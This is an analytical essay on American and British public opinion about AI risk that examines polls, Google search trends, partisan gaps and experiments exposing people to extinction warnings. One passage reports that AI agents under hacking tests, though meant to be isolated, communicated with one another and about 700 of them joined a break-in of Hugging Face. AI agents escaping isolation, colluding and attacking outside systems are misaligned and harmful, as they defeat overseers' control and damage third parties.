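In late August 2025, news media reported that a teenager named Adam Raine had died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot, and that his family was suing the chatbot's maker. Earlier cases had received far less attention. Unlike the letter and the summit, this case had an identifiable victim.

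Polls taken before and after seem to show a large effect. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Part of that increase came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Among people with an opinion, the rise was 8 points.

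YouGov asked more often whether AI's effects on society would be positive or negative, and its figures put the rise earlier.

| YouGov poll | Expect negative effects on society |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | 42% |
| November–December 2024 | 34% |
| March 2025 | 40% |
| April 2025 | 41% |
| June 2025 | 47% |
| August 8–11, 2025 | 45% |
| March–April 2026 | 46% |

Pessimism was as high in June and early August as in the following spring, so the suicide reports seem to have had no lasting effect on it. If Quinnipiac's series followed the same pattern, most of its increase also came before the reports.

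Even the earlier rise in pessimism is doubtful. YouGov (2025) described the share expecting negative effects as rising steadily from 34% to 47% in half a year, but the 34% came from a poll whose respondents were unusually optimistic. Only 28% of workers in that poll were concerned about losing their job or hours to AI, compared with 34% or 35% in four other YouGov polls between 2023 and 2025. Between March 2024 and June 2025, the share expecting negative effects rose by 5 points, which could be chance.

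The choice of polls can also create an apparent effect in the other direction. The share expecting positive effects from AI was 26% in June 2025, 32% in a YouGov poll in early August, 26% in January 2026 (YouGov, *Acceptability of AI Uses*, 2026) and 31% by that spring. Comparing only the August and January polls would make it look as if the suicides had turned people against AI.

Concern about mental health did increase. The share of Americans who were very concerned that AI would make mental health problems worse rose from 33% in March 2025 to 43% in the spring of 2026. Some of that might reflect growing worry about AI in general, and the other 14 harms on YouGov's list offer a way to check. Worry about them rose by an average of 3.6 points. Subtracting that, in what statisticians call a difference-in-differences, leaves

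10 − 3.6 = 6.4 points

that are specific to mental health. The margin is about 6 points, partly because each respondent in 2026 saw only 10 of the 15 harms. Worry about a decline in human oversight also rose by 10 points, and the suicides are an unlikely explanation for that.

The timing somewhat supports an effect. YouGov's June 2025 report gave figures for four of the harms, including deepfakes and dependence on technology, and nearly all of their increase had happened by then. The report did not list mental health among the worries that had grown, so that increase probably came later. The most plausible reading is that concern about mental health rose modestly and stayed higher, while concern about extinction stayed about the same, at 43% in June 2025 and 45% the following spring.

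### What people searched for

Polls record how people answer a pollster's question, while searches show what they look up on their own initiative. Google Trends, the usual source, does not publish the number of searches. It reports an index for each week or month:

index = 100 × (the term's share of all searches in that period) / (its highest share in any period on the chart)

*Super-forecasting the 'technological singularity' risks from artificial intelligence* (Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues, 2022) explains that on Google's scale for search interest, 100 marks the peak, 50 means half as popular, and 0 means there isn't enough data. The scores depend on the region and years charted. If several terms share a chart, Google scales them all to the highest point any of them reached.

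*From Catastrophic to Concrete* uses this index to argue that warnings of extinction haven't engaged the public. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until the suicide reports of late August 2025, when they rose sharply.

A large peak makes earlier changes on a search chart look small. In an invented example, "AI regulation" accounts for 1 in a million searches before the pause letter, 3 in a million after it, and 100 in a million in August 2025. Interest tripled after the letter, but the chart shows a move from 1 to 3 on a scale of 100. The search data show that the suicide reports drew a much larger response than the warnings, but the warnings may still have drawn one.

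The results also depend on the search term. Someone alarmed by the extinction statement might have searched for "Geoffrey Hinton" or "will AI kill us", which the figures for "AI extinction" would not include. People search for a subject for many reasons, including homework. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, which began to apply on August 2, may have prompted some of the interest in regulation, although the late-August timing fits the suicide reports better.

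*Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) avoids relying on one phrase by combining monthly US searches for 20 AI-related terms. It uses the main component, which accounts for 58.8% of the variation, as a general measure of AI's salience. As a check, it compares this measure with the share of people who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, and finds a correlation of 0.57 across only three dates. With three points, two unrelated series would show a correlation at least that strong about 61% of the time, so the check provides almost no evidence about whether searches track awareness.

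The index also doesn't show whether the interest of August 2025 lasted. Searches for "AI regulation" jumped, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* came out in November, less than three months after the reports, so the data end too early to distinguish a spike from a lasting increase. AP-NORC's poll that December showed that AI had not become a leading political issue.

### Whether any event divided the parties

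Through August 2025, none of these events seems to have split Americans by party. The parties had converged on Pew's question since 2023, and in Civiqs' tracking, 66% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans did not trust AI to be safe.

There are hints that the parties' views diverged after that. The table shows the share of people in each party who told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be negative.

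| YouGov poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 41% | 39% | 2 |
| August 8–11, 2025 | 43% | 45% | −2 |
| March–April 2026 | 51% | 41% | 10 |

The last poll included only about 360 Democrats and 310 Republicans, so a 10-point gap is barely outside the margin of error. A related question in the same survey shows no widening. The share who described themselves as "concerned" about advances in AI was 9 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans in both March 2025 and the spring of 2026.

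## The warnings of summer and autumn 2026 and the polls that followed

By the end of September 2026, pollsters had found that almost two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. Hardly any of these polls repeated a question from before the summer, so they don't show how much concern had risen. Quinnipiac University did repeat a question about AI's effect on daily life, and the answers barely changed.

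### From the break-in to the "hoax" remark

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

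The break-in fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than the pause letter or the Bletchley summit do. It was sudden, its victim was a real company, and it suggested that worse could happen. But it injured nobody, and people had to know roughly what an AI agent is to see why it mattered.

Most of the events of September were warnings from inside the industry. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Within days, a senior safety researcher said the chance of AI killing everyone in the next ten years was better than one in ten, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay asking the leading American AI companies to slow down together. It was in the news by September 12, and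 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). On September 14, President Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

### What the pollsters asked

The first poll was Politico's, for which Public First, a London firm, questioned 2,064 US adults online from September 13 to 15. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. News reports rounded the combined 63% up to "about two-thirds". Another 22% thought there was very little risk or none.

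The headline on Landymore's article overstates the poll's findings. Politico asked people how big the risk was, and someone can think a risk is moderate without being terrified of it. The headline's "now" also implies that fewer people used to think so, which a single poll can't show.

Four more American polls followed within two weeks:

- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.
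- YouGov asked from September 18 to 21 how serious AI's risks were.
- AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28 and asked about the pace of AI development, among other things. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe the results.
- Quinnipiac University Poll published its results on September 30. The Turkish news agency Anadolu gave the number of respondents as 1,202 in *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.

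For most of these questions, the closest earlier result comes from a different question, a different pollster or both. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 Americans for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. In May, CBS News (2026) polled people on AI, including subjects such as jobs and the motives of AI companies. From May 9 to 11, YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI development.

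| Poll | What the question was about | Result | Nearest earlier reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 13–15 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher | YouGov, October 2025: 53% somewhat or very likely |
| CBS News, published September 18 | Worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most worried | CBS News, May 2026: other AI topics |
| YouGov, September 18–21 | How serious AI's risks are | Very serious: 53% of Democrats, 29% of Republicans | Quinnipiac, March 2026: 49% and 28% very concerned about AI |
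| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast | YouGov, May 2026: 71% too fast |
| Quinnipiac, published September 30 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned | Quinnipiac, March 2026: 80% concerned about AI in general |
| Quinnipiac, published September 30 | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 53% more harm | Quinnipiac, March 2026: 55% more harm |

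The pollsters also asked for different kinds of judgment. Politico asked respondents to rate the degree of risk and Quinnipiac their degree of concern, while YouGov (2026) asked Britons on September 10 only whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect".

The reported margins of error aren't comparable either. Politico's poll and AP-NORC's were almost the same size, but Politico's margin was 2.2 points and AP-NORC's was 2.9. The formula for a purely random sample gives 2.2 points for Politico's 2,064 respondents, so Politico's margin doesn't seem to account for weighting. If weighting reduced the precision of Politico's poll as much as it reduced AP-NORC's, Politico's margin would be about 3 points.

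### Which results have a baseline

Only the last row of the table compares answers to the same question from the same pollster over a few months. The other polls each measured opinion only once, at least on human extinction.

Politico's 63% is not directly comparable with the 53% who gave a similar answer in October 2025, because it includes people who called the risk "moderate" and may consider it unlikely. Including them makes concern appear to rise by 10 points in eleven months. Counting only those who said "significant" or "almost certain" gives 37%, an apparent fall of 16 points. The Argument's poll in May and June 2026 found that 27% of voters thought extinction likely.

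Even if a poll had repeated the October question exactly, its result would have needed adjusting for any existing trend. In April 2023, 44% of YouGov's respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would end humanity. If the two YouGov questions are close enough to compare, that share rose by about 0.3 points a month between the two polls. At that rate, it would have reached 56% by September 2026 without any new warnings.

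Quinnipiac's 73% is also hard to interpret because the survival question might have produced a figure close to that in March. That month, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about AI without naming a harm, and 80% of adults were very (38%) or somewhat (42%) concerned. In September, the same share, 38%, were very concerned about human survival. Many people who feel uneasy about AI would probably express concern about almost any harm a pollster named, especially one that AI "could potentially" cause.

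The best evidence that concern about extinction had risen comes from YouGov's long-running question about AI ending humanity. By September, YouGov found 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned. If each group makes up 30% of adults, everyone else would have to average 34%, well below both groups, for the national figure to be no higher than the 45% of that spring. That could happen if people in the middle are often unsure, but a rise in the total seems more likely. The September warnings may not have caused any rise, since the share of Americans who named AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction had already reached 34% in August.

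YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after that week's warnings. In 2023, by contrast, Britons' answers to poll questions about AI barely changed after the extinction statement and the months of coverage that followed.

### Daily life and human survival

Quinnipiac's question about daily life is as close to a clean before-and-after comparison as the autumn offers. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good. In September the figures were 53% and 34%. The margin of error for the March poll was 3.3 points, including an allowance for weighting. With the same allowance, September's smaller sample has a margin of about 3.6, and the margin for the change is

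√(3.3² + 3.6²) ≈ 4.9 points.

The true change was between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. The warnings and the other events of those six months didn't make Americans much more pessimistic about their daily lives.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed drift. The same figure rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, or 1 point a month. If we assume that this rise would have continued, the expected share for September is 61%, and the event-study formula gives an effect of −8 points for the intervening events. A break-in by rogue agents and a series of warnings are unlikely to have made people feel better about AI, so the rise had probably ended before the summer. YouGov's polls suggest that pessimism about AI's effects on society had stopped rising by mid-2025, though Gallup (2026) still found that the share who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% between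 its 2025 and 2026 surveys.

Attention to extinction can rise while everyday attitudes stay the same, because a person can enjoy using a chatbot and still fear what its successors might do. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned about survival and 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, so at least 7% of Americans must hold both views. At least 20% were concerned about survival without expecting more harm than good in their daily lives, since only 53% expected that.

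The two attitudes have also moved separately before. Concern about AI ending the human race fell between late 2023 and the end of 2024, while concern about AI in daily life held steady in Pew's polls. Unprompted mentions of AI as a cause of extinction rose between December 2025 and August 2026, but Pew found about the same level of concern about AI in daily life in June 2026 as a year earlier.

The daily-life figure may be so stable because people can draw on their own experience when judging whether AI will improve their daily lives. In March, 47% told Quinnipiac that AI affected their day-to-day lives only a little or not at all. This had hardly changed in a year, even though more people were using AI. The share who used it to look up topics they were curious about had risen from 37% to 51%. A resignation at an AI company gives people no reason to think their chatbot has become worse. The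 warnings bear directly on the question about survival, which nobody can answer from experience.

In the October 2025 poll, 53% of all respondents thought AI likely to destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Using a chatbot is weak evidence that someone doesn't sincerely hold this fear. One person's decision to stop would make no noticeable difference to the risk, and that person would lose a useful tool. A SmarterArticles essay treats the combination of fear and use as a puzzle about belief. It describes a hypothetical reader who hears the warning about a one-in-ten chance of extinction, perhaps mentions it to someone, and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email. The essay raises the question of what such a belief is doing to the people who hold it.

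Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, whose answers show how the concerns can fit together. He was most worried about losing work to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

Answers to one question in the September poll had stayed level since March, but Quinnipiac didn't report an earlier reading for the question about survival. Concern about extinction could therefore have risen a lot over those months or not at all.

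### Whether people believed the warnings

About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction believed their own warnings. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

That is a surprisingly low figure given how little Americans trust these companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the CBS News poll in May, 78% thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace human workers. One explanation is that people find a warning more credible when it seems to go against the speaker's interests. A researcher who resigns gives up a salary, and a chief executive who asks for a slowdown appears to be giving up sales. Another is that distrust may make the warning more believable,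 because people who think a company is reckless won't be surprised to hear that its product is dangerous.

Some of the 26% may still consider AI a serious threat, since a person can believe that and also think Altman exaggerates to attract investors. Politico's figures alone don't show how many of the 26% were among the 22% who saw little or no risk.

Most people who took the danger seriously wanted AI companies to slow down, but how many wanted them to stop depended on the options each poll offered. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing, because more advanced AI could bring large benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% wanted companies to slow down, while only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also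 found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. So Politico's 48% probably includes many people who would have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

### Why the events can't be separated

All five American polls ended after Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and Trump's remark. Each poll therefore gives at most one equation,

change in concern = drift + break-in + METR's report + resignation + essay and endorsements + Trump's remark,

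with six unknowns on the right. For most of the polls even the left side is unknown, since there is no comparable earlier figure.

More frequent polling would have helped somewhat. The resignation and the essay were about four days apart, and the essay and Trump's remark were about two days apart. To detect a change of 5 percentage points from one gap to the next, a pollster would have needed about 770 interviews in each gap, before allowing for weighting. A large polling company could afford that, but it would have had to start before September 8, without knowing that anything was about to happen.

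The CBS News, YouGov, AP-NORC and Quinnipiac results may also reflect other AI news. On September 15, the day Politico's interviews ended, The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working to create a standards body for AI. The next day it carried a report that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the break-in.

A deeper problem is that the events influenced one another. Amodei wrote while the resignation was already causing alarm, Altman and Musk were responding to Amodei, and Trump was responding to a debate that the others had started. The break-in probably made the September warnings more convincing than they would have been a year earlier. If so, there is no single answer to how many points each event contributed, because the effect of one depends on whether the others happened.

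The effects may also have canceled out. Warnings from the industry could have made Republicans more concerned while Trump's remark made them less so, and a poll would then show no change among Republicans. Comparing right-wing voters in the United States and Britain might help separate the two effects, because both groups heard the warnings but the British had less reason to follow Trump's lead. A pollster would need to have asked both groups the same question before and after.

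### Whether the parties moved apart

In YouGov's poll of September 18 to 21, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. The gap was nearly as wide in March, when Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were about AI, so the president's later "hoax" remark probably explains little of it. Views of how fast AI is developing changed more.

| Poll, 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
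|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March 19–23 | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| YouGov, September 18–21 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | AI is developing too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |

The difference between 21 and 24 points is well within sampling error, and the questions weren't the same. There is no sign that the gap on the seriousness of the risks widened between March and September.

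The gap between Republicans and Democrats on the pace of AI seems to have widened by at least 16 points. If each poll included 500 people from each party, the margin of error for that change would be about 10 points. Comparing different pollsters is risky, since AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling while YouGov's members volunteer. But that difference could explain the change in the gap only if it affected Republicans and Democrats differently. The May and June figures in YouGov (2026) also show that small changes in a poll can matter, since the share of independents who thought AI was moving too fast was 10 points lower than three weeks earlier.

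Nearly all of the widening came from Republicans. Zaller's model offers an explanation, which is that Republicans now had a clear message from their leader. Trump had opposed slowing AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage. Politico's results fit this. Harris voters were 10 points more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk (70% against 60%) and 14 points more likely to support a pause (58% against 44%). Equal shares of both groups thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity. Perhaps Trump's position affected what Republicans wanted the government to do more than how dangerous they thought AI was. The 60% also means that most Trump voters rejected the idea that the risk is a hoax, though many answered before the remark or within hours of it.

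Some partisan realignment had begun well before September. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% by August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. The national figure hardly changed, so a poll that reported only totals would have missed the reversal. The shift came before the resignation, the essay and Trump's remark, so they can't have caused it.

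AI still wasn't a typical partisan issue. In AP-NORC's September poll, most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on keeping AI under human control and on protecting workers. About 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle the issue better. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

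The same figures on pace give another reason to doubt that Americans' views of AI in general changed in September. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, about the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents weren't sure, and 75% of those with an opinion thought so, so the share may even have fallen by September. Opinion about pace was already so lopsided that there were few people left for a new warning to persuade.

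### October and November

Polls from later in the autumn show that Americans were wary of AI, but they do not show that the events of September made them warier. In a Chapman University survey released on October 20, Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change, cyberterrorism or running short of money (Marketplace, *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, 2026). Fear of AI also ranked above fear of a loved one dying or becoming seriously ill (Tangermann, *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, 2026).

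This striking result concerns immediate harms more than extinction. The ranking also measures how many people say they fear something, not how strongly they fear it. Few parents, for example, would accept a child's serious illness in exchange for protection from AI's effects on the economy. A higher place in the ranking than the year before could be due to anything that happened in between.

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published on November 16, Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys with different wordings and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Pew did its interviews in June, so these figures can't reflect the break-in or anything after it. The agreement among the surveys is good evidence that opinion was negative overall, but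 it doesn't show whether opinion changed in September.

A pollster could find out whether part of the September concern was temporary, even without a poll from before the warnings. Suppose the warnings had raised the share who saw at least a moderate risk by 10 points, to September's 63%, and that this increase halves every two months. By early December, 4 points of it would remain, and the share would have fallen to 57%. If Public First repeated Politico's question with another 2,064 people, it could detect a fall of about 4 points or more. A fall would suggest that the warnings affected some people only briefly. If the share stayed at 63%, the warnings could have had either a lasting effect or none.

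## Studies that expose people to warnings of extinction

Warnings that AI could wipe out humanity slightly raise people's estimates of the danger. In the two main studies, the clearest increases were about 6% or 7% of the length of the answer scale. The larger study found no consistent evidence that such warnings make people take other harms from AI less seriously. Both studies measured people's views right after the warning, so neither shows how long the change lasted.

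Some of these studies are survey experiments, and others questioned people just before and just after a warning.

### The distraction objection

Some critics object to extinction warnings because they think the warnings distract from harm AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how public debate deals with risk, responds to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today.

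*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the objection into two premises: talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and anything that does so distracts people from AI's present harms. The paper questions the first premise because the success of ChatGPT, which also made more people worry about where AI was heading, is a simpler explanation for the investment. It questions the second because extra investment needn't reduce attention to present harms. But it accepts that technology executives could distract from those harms when they resist regulation and promote self-regulation instead.

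Warnings of extinction could distract individuals or institutions. Someone who reads about extinction might worry less about biased algorithms, as the idea of a finite pool of worry suggests. Editors, legislators and funders might also give extinction the space, time and money they would otherwise have given to bias. An experiment on newspaper readers can test only the effect on individuals.

### Three experiments with headlines

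Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran that test on 10,800 different people. They recruited 3,000 Americans through Prolific in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each experiment had four main groups. Three of them each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

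Participants then judged extinction-type risks, immediate harms and benefits. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked about capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. They realized that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately about likelihood (within the next ten years) and impact (how significant the outcome would be). In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

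The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's answers, compared with the control group. The adjusted P is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without a correction about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if none were true.

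| What people judged | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
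| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven effects on immediate harms were positive, though only one was clearly more than chance. If the headlines had distracted people from these harms, the effects should have been mostly negative.

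The exception is the May result for impact, which is the largest effect in the table and only just misses the 5% threshold. June's larger experiment didn't reproduce it, and its result is precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. A simple average of the two results is about −0.16, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so a small reduction remains possible. People who have just read about human extinction may rate job losses as less significant by comparison without caring less about them.

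The claim in the paper's title that such stories "do not distract" is therefore a little too strong. Hoes was more careful in University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

In the June experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and considered AI more capable of causing them, even if they had just read the extinction headlines. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is surprising given that existential harm includes human extinction. Perhaps people who find extinction implausible don't take the words "if it were to occur" literally.

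The three questions measured beliefs about what AI might do, not how worried people were. Someone could become less worried about bias while still thinking it just as likely. Rating each harm separately also lets people rate all of them highly, whereas ranking makes them choose, as a politician with limited time must. The first two experiments included rankings, but Hoes and Gilardi's main test of distraction relies on the ratings.

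### One set of headlines and years of coverage

Many people in the control group would already have come across the pause letter or the extinction statement in 2023, so the experiments measured only the effect of seeing five more headlines. If earlier coverage had already distracted the public from immediate harms, it would have affected both groups equally, and the experiments would not have detected it.

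The extinction headlines in the experiments also did not displace other news, so participants saw no less about bias or misinformation. But a newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has to leave another story off it. If agenda-setting works as McCombs and Shaw believed, this displacement is how years of coverage would change the public's priorities.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar view. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Testing that argument would take a different kind of study, such as one tracking how much parliamentary time or grant money went to each kind of harm.

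### A book event at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied a much longer exposure than five headlines, which take a minute or two to read. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

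About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints.

The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer afterward, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

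Kestin and Soares also asked how much people had heard about these arguments before that day. One person had heard nothing at all. The others divide as follows:

| Had heard or read | People | Higher | Same | Lower | Mean shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
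| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The −4 comes from two people, each of whom must have moved down by about one range. Kestin and Soares call the result tentative and suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but a result from only two people doesn't need an explanation.

Random changes can't explain the overall rise. If people had been equally likely to move up or down, 29 or more of the 35 who changed their estimates would have raised them only about once in 17,000 tries. Outside news is also an unlikely cause, since only about an hour passed between the surveys. But the study had no control group, and an hour spent thinking about extinction might raise people's estimates whatever the speaker argues. To test this, a second audience could have answered the same questions before and after a debate that a skeptic won.

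Social pressure is harder to rule out. People had just listened to a speaker argue for a high number, and they answered the same question again right away. The survey was anonymous, which reduces the pressure, but people can want to be agreeable even when nobody is checking. Kestin and Soares take it as a sign of real changes of mind that people whose estimates shifted also tended to become more confident. It could equally mean that these people picked up the speaker's confidence.

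Self-selection can't explain a rise within the same people, but it limits who the result applies to. Before the talk, the median attendee put the risk at around 50%. AI experts surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% on nearly the same question, without the assumption that companies would be unimpeded. An audience that expects to agree may be easier to persuade, or its estimates may have less room to rise. The comparison also leaves out 40 people who answered the first survey but couldn't be matched to a second. If none of them changed their minds, the average shift falls to about 4.4 points.

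Soares spoke at the event, co-wrote both the book and the study, and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI. Kestin ran the conversation. Neither was a neutral judge of whether the event worked, but they published the counts needed to check their arithmetic and listed most of these limitations themselves.

The difference between newcomers and experts is also uncertain because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Attendees who had just heard several surprising arguments might have concluded that they had known only "a little" beforehand, and those who heard nothing new that they had known "a great deal". That would produce the pattern in the table even if familiarity had no effect. Different starting estimates are a less likely explanation, since the two groups gave similar estimates before the talk.

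### AI experts and smaller studies

If familiarity with AI risk makes people less likely to change their views, AI experts should change theirs very little. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. They rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three contained warnings: one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about machines with the wrong goals, an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used for comparison, was a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention extinction.

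Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field suggests that experts have settled worldviews and may be defensive about them, but the experiment was too small to show this. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the difference between two texts would have had to be around half a point on the five-point scale to be detectable. That is about twice the effect Hoes and Gilardi found among the public, so experts could have reacted just as strongly without Field detecting it.

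Not all machine-learning experts know the arguments about extinction either. In Field's sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. People who knew the idea were somewhat less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). They may have become more worried after learning about the arguments, or they may have looked into the arguments because they were already worried.

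Smaller studies report much larger effects, largely because of how they measure change. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for safe AI, showed people about three minutes of material on catastrophic risks. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned and 21% much more concerned. But people's reports of how their own views have changed can be badly wrong, as they were after Three Mile Island.

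Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* describes a better method, in which participants rate their concern from 0 to 10 before and after seeing a news item. The Observatory also repeats its open question about likely causes of human extinction. That question works well in an ordinary poll, but someone who has just watched a report about AI causing extinction could easily write "AI" without having been persuaded that it is a likely cause.

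### *The Day After*

All these audiences were small compared with the one for *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States that ABC broadcast on November 20, 1983. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that about 100 million people watched it. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons and conservatives both expected the film to have a large effect. The campaigners organized viewing parties and hoped it would win people over, while conservatives feared it would cause panic.

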